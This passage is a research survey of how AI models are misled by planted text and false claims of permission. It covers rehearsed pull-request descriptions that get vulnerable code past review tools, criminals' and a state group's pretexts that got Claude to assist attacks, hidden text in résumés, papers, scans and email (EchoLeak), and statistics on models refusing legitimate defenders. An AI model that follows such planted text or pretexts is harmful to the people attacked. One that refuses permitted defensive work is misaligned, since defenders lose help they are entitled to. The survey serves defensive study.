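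Compared with a neutral prompt, one that stressed the benefit of quickly clearing safe code lowered vulnerability detection by an average of 25 points. For the five models with public weights, detection was an average of 18 points lower when they were told that a senior security engineer, rather than a new junior developer, had written the code. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was under one point.

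A novice's code may well deserve a closer look, which could justify some of this behaviour but not the increase in false alarms on sound code. When the context made a model flag code it had previously passed, the model often named a flaw that did not exist.

Neither Cloudflare nor Thornton measured false alarms in their experiments on comments, so a rise in detection could mean that a model had become more discerning or just more likely to flag any code. The reasons behind a correct verdict also need checking. With a neutral prompt, five of the six models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested named a flaw unrelated to the known one in most of the vulnerable files they flagged.

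### Attackers who can rehearse

An outsider usually can't change a review tool's instructions, but anyone who submits a pull request writes its description. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested what this allows on private copies of real projects that used either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, two popular review tools. Each of their 33 pull requests reintroduced a vulnerability that the project had already fixed. When the pull requests had plain descriptions, the tools rejected 29.

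Ready-made claims of authority or correctness changed only one rejection into an approval in 264 tests, and the tool rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. Such claims could also lead to a rejection. Claude Code approved one change with a plain description but rejected it when the description falsely promised to improve security, because the code weakened it.

By contrast, when a language model wrote a description for each change, the tools approved 15 of the 33 pull requests at the first attempt. They approved 32 after the model revised the descriptions up to ten times in response to the tools' objections. Four of those 32 had also passed with a plain description, so the misleading text accounts for at most 28 approvals. When the researchers repeated the reviews that had ended in approval, Claude Code approved the change again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

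The attacker could rehearse this way because many open-source projects publish how their review tool is set up. The project sees only the final version, not the failed attempts. This attacker is stronger than the one in Canale's triage experiment, who saw only the verdict and not the reasons for it.

The one pull request that never passed contained a call to a function that can run arbitrary code. CodeRabbit flagged it every time, whatever the description said.

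Misleading comments can become much more effective when an attacker revises them using a detector's feedback. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, report that comments revised this way hid over 90% of the vulnerabilities that each of four AI detectors had previously found. This is consistent with Thornton's result because the attacker could make dozens of attempts on each vulnerability and needed only one to succeed. The detectors ran on small or older models, so the rate may be lower for current models.

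Shahriar and colleagues tested an attack that used one fixed set of misleading details about the author, the change and earlier checks. Its success varied widely by model. The attack hid 97% of the vulnerabilities that Llama 3.3 had previously detected, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An explicit warning not to trust such details reduced the rates to 6% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5.2, but the rate for Claude rose to 25%. A company therefore can't assume that a warning will help without testing it on the model it uses.

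### Whether to remove the comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code, and calls this "highly effective", but reports no test of it. Based on its figures, the benefit seems to depend on the model. Removing 20 comments would have raised detection from 67% to 90% with the most vulnerable model, but removing 1,000 would have lowered average detection across all seven models, because that many comments made the scripts easier to detect.

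Thornton advises against removing the comments, arguing that this deprives weaker models of useful information. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% with the misleading comments to 89% without them, and Perplexity's fell by one point, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved by three to four points. DeepSeek had also scored 89% at the start, on the bare programs. Removing the misleading comments therefore only took away DeepSeek's four-point gain with them, which may have been due to chance.

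The best evidence for removal comes from the rehearsed attacks. When Alexopoulos and colleagues hid the description from the review tool, 16 of the 32 approved pull requests no longer passed. Hiding the comments and commit messages (programmers' short notes on each change) as well stopped another 12. The four that still passed were the ones that had passed with a plain description.

Honest comments have some value because they can explain what code is supposed to do. Wu and Nita-Rotaru cite earlier research in which comments improved vulnerability detection, so they prefer to remove only the claims that a model can't verify from the visible code. Removing such claims was the most effective of the four defences they tested, and instructions to distrust comments gave little protection.

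A review tool could also run the model twice, once with the comments and once without. Thornton tried this and counted a flaw as detected if either review found it, which gave a detection rate of 96.1%. This method would also combine the false alarms from both reviews. A company could instead base the verdict on the code alone and check the comments separately for anything suspicious, since few honest programmers write thousands of lines to assure an AI model that their script is harmless.

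### Adding the findings of a conventional scanner

Thornton's most successful defence gave the model the findings of a conventional code scanner, a program that searches for known flaws using fixed rules. Detection rose from about 92.5% without a defence to 96.9%.

That figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. Thornton had confirmed that scanners could detect every vulnerability in the test, so their findings could point the model to the right answer each time. The scoring counted a vulnerability as detected if the model's answer contained a suitable keyword, which the scanner's finding could supply. The test also included no code without vulnerabilities, so it could not show whether mistaken findings would cause false alarms on such code.

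Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested models on both vulnerable and repaired code and found much less benefit from giving them a code analyser's notes. The notes accurately listed which safety checks a function contained and which it lacked. In the two model set-ups that received the full notes, accuracy rose by only two points, which could be chance.

False notes had a larger effect, but mainly when they were reassuring. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, deepseek-chat found 64% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 75% with accurate notes about the same operations. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms about repaired code did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 set-ups Liu and Gao tested. In several, accuracy improved because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found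 it.

Deepseek-chat openly disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each statement against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually identify a false assurance, but often did not check the statement unless asked to.

Liu and Gao therefore made checking the notes against the code a separate step and showed the model which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were accurate. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which may be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as unverified claims had at first seemed to help even more, but when Liu and Gao repeated the test on other code, the gain was much smaller and could have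 been due to chance.

Scanners make such mistakes even without an attacker. An attacker can also fake a scanner's report in a comment or a pull request, so a review tool should take findings directly from the scanner and discard any that arrive with the code.

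## Claims of permission in requests to AI systems

A model that reviews code can compare a misleading comment with what the program does. But when someone asks an AI service for help with a security task, the only evidence may be the request itself, all of it written by the person asking.

Suppose a user gives an AI system the address of a web server and asks whether the server has a particular published flaw. The server's owner would need the answer to decide whether to install an update, and an intruder would need it to decide whether to attack. Both can make this dual-use request in the same words, and the record of who owns the server is kept elsewhere, for example by its hosting company. Filters for prompt injection don't help, since users of an AI service are entitled to give it instructions.

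A system that has to answer or refuse can judge the content of the request, the purpose the user states and the user's verified identity:

| What the system judges | In the server example | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A question about one known flaw | How much harm an answer could do |
| Stated purpose | "I run this server" | Very little, because an intruder can type it just as easily |
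| Verified identity | A name and employer that the provider has checked | Who is asking, but not who owns the server |

Some requests can be judged by their content alone. A request to lock a hospital's files and demand payment is not defensive, whoever sends it. Most security work is less clear, and the evidence suggests that models have often relied on the stated purpose in those cases.

### Logs from criminals' own machines

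Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, which use a model to write and run programs, save a record of the user's prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of such records. The owners of the records had exposed them online through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

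Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated tricks. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others said the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One fraudster saved a general claim of permission in the assistant's memory, so that it applied to every later session. Dividing up risky work also succeeded, according to Talos.

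In one case, an operator wanted to email account notices to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up to the operator's site and the messages came close to phishing. When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to the site's former users, the model dropped its objection and supplied an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. Unlike the question about the server, this conversation contained evidence against the operator's claim, so a more careful model could have rejected it.

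Models refused some requests, with mixed results. One resisted a user who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic tool. Another refused to probe an app for weaknesses, and the user switched to a model without safeguards. In several cases, a model asked for a written agreement or the address of the bug bounty programme, but sometimes continued after the user merely repeated the words "bug bounty". A written agreement is easy to forge, so asking for one helps only if someone confirms it with the company it names.

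Talos concludes that the safeguards gave little protection. The study supports this for the people in its sample, but it can't show how often models refuse criminals in general, because the sample contains people who used AI enough to leave long records and were careless enough to expose them. A criminal who gave up after one refusal would leave little to find. Talos gives no refusal rate, and nobody can calculate one without a count of all the requests.

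The logs also don't show how much the claims of permission affected the model's responses. Much of the work was ordinary programming, such as setting up databases and mail servers, which a model might have done without being given a reason. Measuring the effect would require sending the same requests without the claims.

Some of the users may also have been honest. One had listed the systems that a private bug bounty programme allowed people to test, and Talos thought this user was probably a legitimate researcher. Another worked on a test environment and had a report in a security company's name, but also had the model try about 1.9 million passwords against a login. Talos often could not tell whether a client had hired the person or the person had invented the story to persuade the model, and a model that sees only one conversation has even less evidence to judge by.

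### A spying campaign presented as security testing

State-backed attackers have used the same pretext. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected and stopped, and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group told Claude, Anthropic's model, that its work was defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation without human direction, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The law firm Paul Weiss summarises the report in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*.

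The false role mattered more here than it would in a single conversation, because an agent that accepts it at the start can act on it many times before a person checks again. Anthropic describes its safeguards as generally effective. This single campaign, known because Anthropic caught it, can neither confirm nor refute that, because it provides no information about attempts that failed immediately or went unnoticed.

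### Defenders who were refused

Models already refuse some requests from honest defenders, and making them more suspicious could lead to more of these refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

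The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates were highest for some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

"Refused" here includes answers that recommended consulting a professional and answers too general to act on, so the share of flat refusals would be lower. A program identified all the answers counted as refusals by looking for typical phrases.

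The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce a gap even if the statements had no effect. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and submitted the same tasks again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to get round the safeguards.

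The effect is plausible but rests on few cases. The percentages imply that only about 130 exchanges mentioned permission, so removing the statements prevented a net of about ten refusals. The keywords used to find these exchanges included "training" and "authorized", which can also appear in questions that claim no permission. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of permission with attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", appears to represent five refusals in ten exchanges, based on the other percentages.

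Attack vocabulary on its own was associated with a refusal rate of 30.5%, compared with 11.2% without it. But by the same calculation, such words appeared in only about one in eight refused requests. A statistical model that used the meaning of the whole request predicted refusals much better than one that used only the vocabulary and the claims of permission. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the AI models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

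These results seem to contradict the Talos study, in which claims of permission often worked. But the two studies used different requests and probably different models. Both results could also hold for the same model, if a claim of permission makes it more likely to comply in a long conversation about code but less likely to comply when asked a single question about malware.

The competition models are now old, but many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

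A person whose question is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent responding to an intrusion may be unable to do either, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is complete. The agent's standing instructions would also usually include a statement that it has permission, and in their study such statements were associated with more refusals. They did not test agents, so this remains a prediction.

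### Why stricter refusals can't solve both problems

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000 requests that look equally suspicious, 980 from defenders and 20 from attackers. Suppose also that 90% of each group claim to have permission, and that 90% of the defenders but only 5% of the attackers use an account whose owner the provider has verified. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison of four policies:

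| Policy | Defenders refused | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse everyone | 980 | 0 |
| Answer those who claim permission | 98 | 18 |
| Answer those with a verified account | 98 | 1 |

The first two policies trade one kind of error for the other. The third refuses 98 defenders and stops only two attackers, because the claim is equally common in both groups. The fourth also refuses 98 defenders but stops 19 attackers. Its advantage depends entirely on the assumption that verified accounts are hard for attackers to get.

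A refusal also prevents less harm than the table suggests if the attacker can use another model. In the Talos case, the user who switched to a model without safeguards completed the work. A defender whose employer allows only approved tools may not be able to switch. But the attacker's alternative may be less capable, so refusals by the strongest models can still slow an attacker down.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

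Both companies now relax their safeguards for security professionals whose identities they have verified. OpenAI introduced its programme in February 2026. Its original rules, set out in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, barred even verified users from using the models to steal data, create malware or run tests without permission. By April, OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models do and more on checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

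The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access, and OpenAI divides it into a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for offensive testing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. At the start of December 2026, the two compared as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals |
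| Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations | Red Team Access, for organisations, with up to 75 users |
| Most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval within Red | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users |
| Who turns it on in a large company | An administrator, then the user for each request | An administrator |

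An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company must supply its registration details and confirm that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, it also needs evidence of competence, such as testers with recognised certificates, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

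Approval changes the safeguards on the account, so a verified defender doesn't have to persuade the model in each conversation. This avoids the problem that Campbell and colleagues found with typed claims. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious intent. Both companies warn that approved users may still be refused help with legitimate work.

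The defensive tiers may make little difference for the most sensitive tasks. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports OpenAI's own tests of advanced work such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Red customers, completed 95% of these requests. The general model it came from, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2% with Blue access. Because the two models are closely related, most of the gap probably comes from refusals rather than a lack of skill. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue.

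The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed. An independent researcher normally can't apply for Red, however good their reasons.

Verification still excludes some honest users. A small testing firm that can't show any of the industry credentials on Anthropic's list must have been registered for at least a year, so a legitimate new firm could fail. Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team reviews were taking longer because of demand. A company that first discovers it needs access during an intrusion will probably get it too late.

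### What an identity check leaves open

A verified tester who asks about a web server may still have no right to test it. The provider has checked the tester's identity, and perhaps their employer, but not their relationship to that server. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit approved users to systems they own or have permission to test, but this is a rule users agree to follow.

Providers can sometimes check whether a customer controls a system. When a customer uses Claude through another company's cloud service, Anthropic has them run a command in their cloud account to show that they administer it. This confirms which account should get access, but it doesn't show which systems the customer may test. A similar check on the system to be tested would exclude most strangers, but an intruder who had already taken it over could also pass.

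Verified accounts are also a target for theft, because a thief who signs in as a verified tester gets the tester's access while the identity on file is still correct. Axios reports that some of the criminals in the Talos study appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts. To make account theft harder, OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key. Anthropic requires companies with Defense Access to replace, at least every seven days, the keys their programs use to reach the model, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier.

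Contractors are another weak point. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at cyberattacks for general release. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Fortune (2026), both citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum were using it on the day of the announcement. One member had a genuine reason for access, as an employee of a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. The others did not, but the group used that person's credentials and guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems.

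Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

The providers rely on monitoring to catch verified people who misuse their access. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. OpenAI added more frequent checks on high-risk requests for GPT-6 Cyber. Verified users can be identified if they attack someone, which should deter many people, but probably not an intruder using a stolen account or a government willing to take the risk. In October 2026, Anthropic said its reasons for turning applicants down included the danger that advanced capabilities could be diverted or that someone could compel an organisation to share its access.

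Providers can also limit what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can direct the model, and much lower when the user gets only a finished product such as a patch. Its Claude Security service scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, without letting the customer instruct Mythos directly. This reduces the provider's need to judge the user's intentions. However, a list of flaws is dual-use if the code belongs to someone else. A penetration tester who has to demonstrate a working attack would also need more than a patch.

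### An internal assistant that takes an employee's word

Companies face a smaller version of this problem when they give employees an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant can search personnel files, and an employee types that they are covering for the payroll manager this week and need the staff's bank details. This may well be true, since people often cover for each other, but a curious colleague or an outsider who had stolen the employee's password would type the same thing.

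An employer can check the claim much more easily than a public AI service can. It knows which account has signed in, and its staff directory lists that person's job. If the assistant opens files with the employee's own permissions, the system holding the bank details will refuse an account without payroll access, whatever the employee claims. An employee who really is covering for the manager can ask for temporary access, and granting it leaves a record.

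The risk arises when the assistant has its own account, which can open every file, and a written instruction to share payroll data only with payroll staff. The model then has to decide who counts as payroll staff, and it may have no evidence except the employee's statement. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its legitimate powers tricks it into using them.

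If a user says they work in payroll and the assistant saves this to memory as a fact, it may rely on the claim in later conversations where nobody repeats it. The assistant should therefore look up the user's role each time instead of remembering what the user said.

A help-desk bot that resets passwords can't verify a locked-out employee by looking up the account, and an intruder can also claim to have lost a phone. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a high-security account setting, under which its support staff cannot reset the password or change the sign-in methods. A member who is locked out needs a recovery key saved in advance and must then wait 48 hours. Someone who has lost every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

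Few employers could treat their staff this way, but unlike OpenAI, they usually have somebody who knows the person. The bot can take the details and pass the case to the employee's manager, using the phone number in the staff directory rather than one the caller supplies. This takes longer than an automatic reset, and most of the people delayed are honest employees who have lost a phone.

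## Decision support in medicine, hiring and office work

Job applicants write most of the evidence employers use to judge them, and authors of research papers and senders of email are in a similar position. Organisations now use language models to advise on this material. As in security work, the models are prone to following planted instructions and accepting false claims. The settings differ in who can plant the text, what they gain from changing a recommendation and who might notice.

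### Invented research in medical advice

Patients supply much of a medical chatbot's input, and most of them want the right answer. So the attacker in the main experiments is a third party who changes what the patient or doctor sends to the model.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between a patient and a model in 12 clinical scenarios. Partway through, a program added text to the patient's message. In some scenarios, the text promoted red ginseng or an opioid with claims tailored to the patient's case. In others, it supported a dangerous drug with invented research summaries and guidelines. The researchers ran three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) through each scenario three times with the added text and three times without it.

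The models recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with added text (94.4%) and in four of the 108 without it. In 75 of the 108 conversations with added text, the models were still giving the bad advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient, while the other two models recommended it every time.

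The researchers then tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five runs with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger models can therefore fail in this way, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of about one half, and one scenario can't represent all of medicine.

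The attacker must be able to alter messages on their way to the model, for example with a malicious browser extension. Such an extension could often edit the answer on the patient's screen directly, without deceiving the model. The weakness matters more where an attacker can supply text but can't edit the answer directly, as with a web page or document that the model retrieves. Lee and colleagues mention these routes but did not test them.

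A ginseng seller would have an obvious motive to make a chatbot promote ginseng. The motive for making one recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient is much less obvious, unless the attacker wants to cause harm. Patients using a chatbot on their own would struggle to notice either attack because they may not know that the cited research doesn't exist.

False medical statements can also mislead a model even when they contain no instructions. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the hospital system's chief AI officer warns that one misleading phrase can produce a confident but entirely wrong answer. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a larger test of 20 models, which included real hospital discharge notes with a single false recommendation inserted by the researchers. An honest mistake in a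 patient's notes could have the same effect, so a hospital has reason to worry about this weakness even if nobody attacks it.

### Text hidden in scans and surgical video

Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, on a disc or through a server, which gives an outsider a chance to alter them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue samples. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without planted text that told the model to report a healthy organ. The text appeared in the prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. Across 594 attacks, the models missed far more cancers:

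| Model | Cancers missed, no planted text | Cancers missed, planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the planted text was large and clear enough for a doctor to see. Text too faint for people to notice worked much less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text was clear but only 14% when it was faint, perhaps because it could not read the faint text either. GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly with faint text as with clear text.

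Clusmann and colleagues also asked a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this did not reliably help. Instructing the models to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did little for the other three models. All 18 images showed cancer, so the experiment could not test whether making a model more alert to malicious content would also lead it to report cancer in healthy patients.

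*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with this study, tested four newer models on 100 short video clips. The models were asked, for example, whether a needle was visible or how skilled the surgeon was. Planted text in the prompt cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. The other three scored 65–74% without the planted text and 21–26% with it. Text in the video itself lowered accuracy more the longer it stayed on the screen.

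In a part of this study that comes close to testing a cover story, the researchers captioned ten clips of bleeding with a false statement that there was none. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding every time without the caption but only 77% of the time with it. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 42%. When a caption falsely reported bleeding in ten clips that showed none, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering helped Qwen but made GPT-o4-mini-high worse.

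A surgeon looking at the same screen would probably notice both the caption and the blood. A radiologist has a similar chance with a scan, unless the hospital uses the model to decide which scans radiologists read and in what order.

Both teams say the likely attackers are insiders, hostile states and criminals who want to extort money from a hospital. All the attacks were simulated, and neither study reports a real case.

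### Hidden skills in job applications

In hiring, the applicant both writes the document and benefits from a better score. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that the applicant controls the entire document, but that a recruiter may open it. Text added to mislead the software therefore has to be readable by the software but invisible on the page, for example white letters on a white background.

Some job applicants hide text in their résumés to influence AI screening tools. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for hidden text. Manual checks suggest that about 86% of such flags are correct, which would leave roughly 1,750 real cases. The researchers call their 1% a lower bound because the search may have missed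 some cases, but false flags inflate that figure.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés had hidden lists of skills, extra work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. Some of those skills may have been genuine, but false ones are a cover story, which injection filters tend to miss. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, Prompt Guard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging well over 9,000 résumés. Comparing the text that software extracts with the text visible on the page worked much better, because it doesn't depend on what the hidden words mean.

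The study's figures do not clearly show the increase in the practice that its summary describes. In the dataset covering the longest period, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, so much of the hidden text may target older software that counts matching words.

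Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to examine and did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone. The evidence for an effect comes from the laboratory. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a single résumé that either praised the candidate or told the models to rank that candidate first.

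When all ten applicants were equally qualified, each would otherwise finish in position 5.5 on average, so the largest possible average gain was 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, unattributed praise raised a candidate by 4.2 places, about as much as an instruction did (4.1). With GPT-4o-mini, praise raised a candidate by only 0.6 places and an instruction by 2.4.

In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had only five years. Adding an instruction to the résumé of a less experienced applicant raised that applicant by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The five less experienced applicants could not have averaged worse than eighth place without the instruction, so the one with the instruction must have finished at about first or second on average with DeepSeek. Baxi and colleagues say that less experienced applicants occasionally outranked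 more experienced ones, but with DeepSeek in this test that was evidently the normal result.

The advantage shrank as more applicants added the same sentence, and with DeepSeek it was almost gone once about 80% of them had done so. The share of real applicants who hide text is far lower. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, about 90% of pools of ten contain none and nearly all the others contain exactly one, which is when the sentence worked best. However, most real applicants who hide text use keywords rather than praise or instructions, and this experiment did not test keywords.

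A recruiter who reads a résumé containing hidden text sees nothing unusual, and the applicants who lose a place to that candidate never see the file. Only the employer could compare the visible text with the text extracted from the file, and it has to decide to do so before anyone complains.

### Hidden text in research papers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers paste the paper into a language model and submit its output, even where the rules forbid this, so an author can benefit from addressing the model directly in the paper.

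Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on a public preprint server in July 2025 with hidden instructions to give a favourable review. Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers, while others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would use a neutral instruction, whereas all the hidden instructions favoured the authors. The count includes only papers with the hidden text in a public version, so it would miss any whose authors removed the text after review.

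*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models reviewed four versions of one urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws. Adding a hidden sentence that praised the article and recommended acceptance raised the share of "accept" recommendations from 0% to nearly 100% in three small models. The share of reviews in which the model found every flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. When the researchers asked for strict criticism, GPT-4o-mini stopped recommending acceptance but still asked only for minor revisions.

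In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 on 180 medical manuscripts. They first asked each model for a recommendation, then hid text in the manuscript that demanded the opposite. The models changed 84.4% of their recommendations, and still changed 76.8% when the prompt warned them to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript.

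Those totals mostly describe an attack that no author would want. The models had at first accepted 89% of the papers, so most of the hidden text asked for rejection. Separating the two directions gives a different picture:

| | Accepted papers changed to "reject" (643 tests) | Rejected papers changed to "accept" (77 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 86% | 75% |
| Hidden text and a warning | 81% | 40% |

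Even the 75% probably overstates what an author would gain. Rejections were rare, and each model read each paper only once before the researchers added the hidden text, so a second reading might have produced an acceptance without it. Chance is unlikely to explain the first column, where so many acceptances became rejections. A rival who could alter a submission could therefore often get it rejected, but authors normally submit their own files.

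The design of the reviewing system also matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several systems on 50 rejected papers with planted text. One system's scores changed only slightly by one measure, possibly because the model that combined its reviews never received the planted text.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence from real use of the technique. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in every submitted paper for any language model to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers checked each case by hand and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

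The ICML case shows that hidden text can change the reviews people submit, and that hundreds of reviewers either missed the changes or left them in. It doesn't show how often the text works, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model without being detected. It also doesn't show that any author has gained an acceptance this way. Asking a model to include two odd phrases is a smaller request than asking it for a favourable verdict, and other reviewers and an editor also influence the decision.

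### An email that could make Copilot disclose data

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text that the employee's AI office assistant may read. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching the emails and files that its user can open, so an outsider's email can end up in the same prompt as confidential documents. To obtain those documents, the outsider must first get the filter that checks incoming text to classify the email as safe.

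In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Copilot, known as EchoLeak and listed as CVE-2025-32711. A filter meant to detect email designed to manipulate the assistant classified the researchers' message as harmless, so Copilot could retrieve it as ordinary material and act on it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers got Copilot to find data elsewhere in the user's account and put it in a web request that an attacker could observe. The attack required no password and no action by the victim.

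Microsoft fixed the flaw in its online service and said it knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, which is accurate if "real-world" refers to the product, but the known attack was a controlled demonstration.

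An earlier flaw in the same assistant gave the user a chance to stop the theft, because the data left the company only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the attack, in which a phishing email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in that link. Microsoft received a report of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July. The filter's mistake in EchoLeak was more serious because that attack needed no click.

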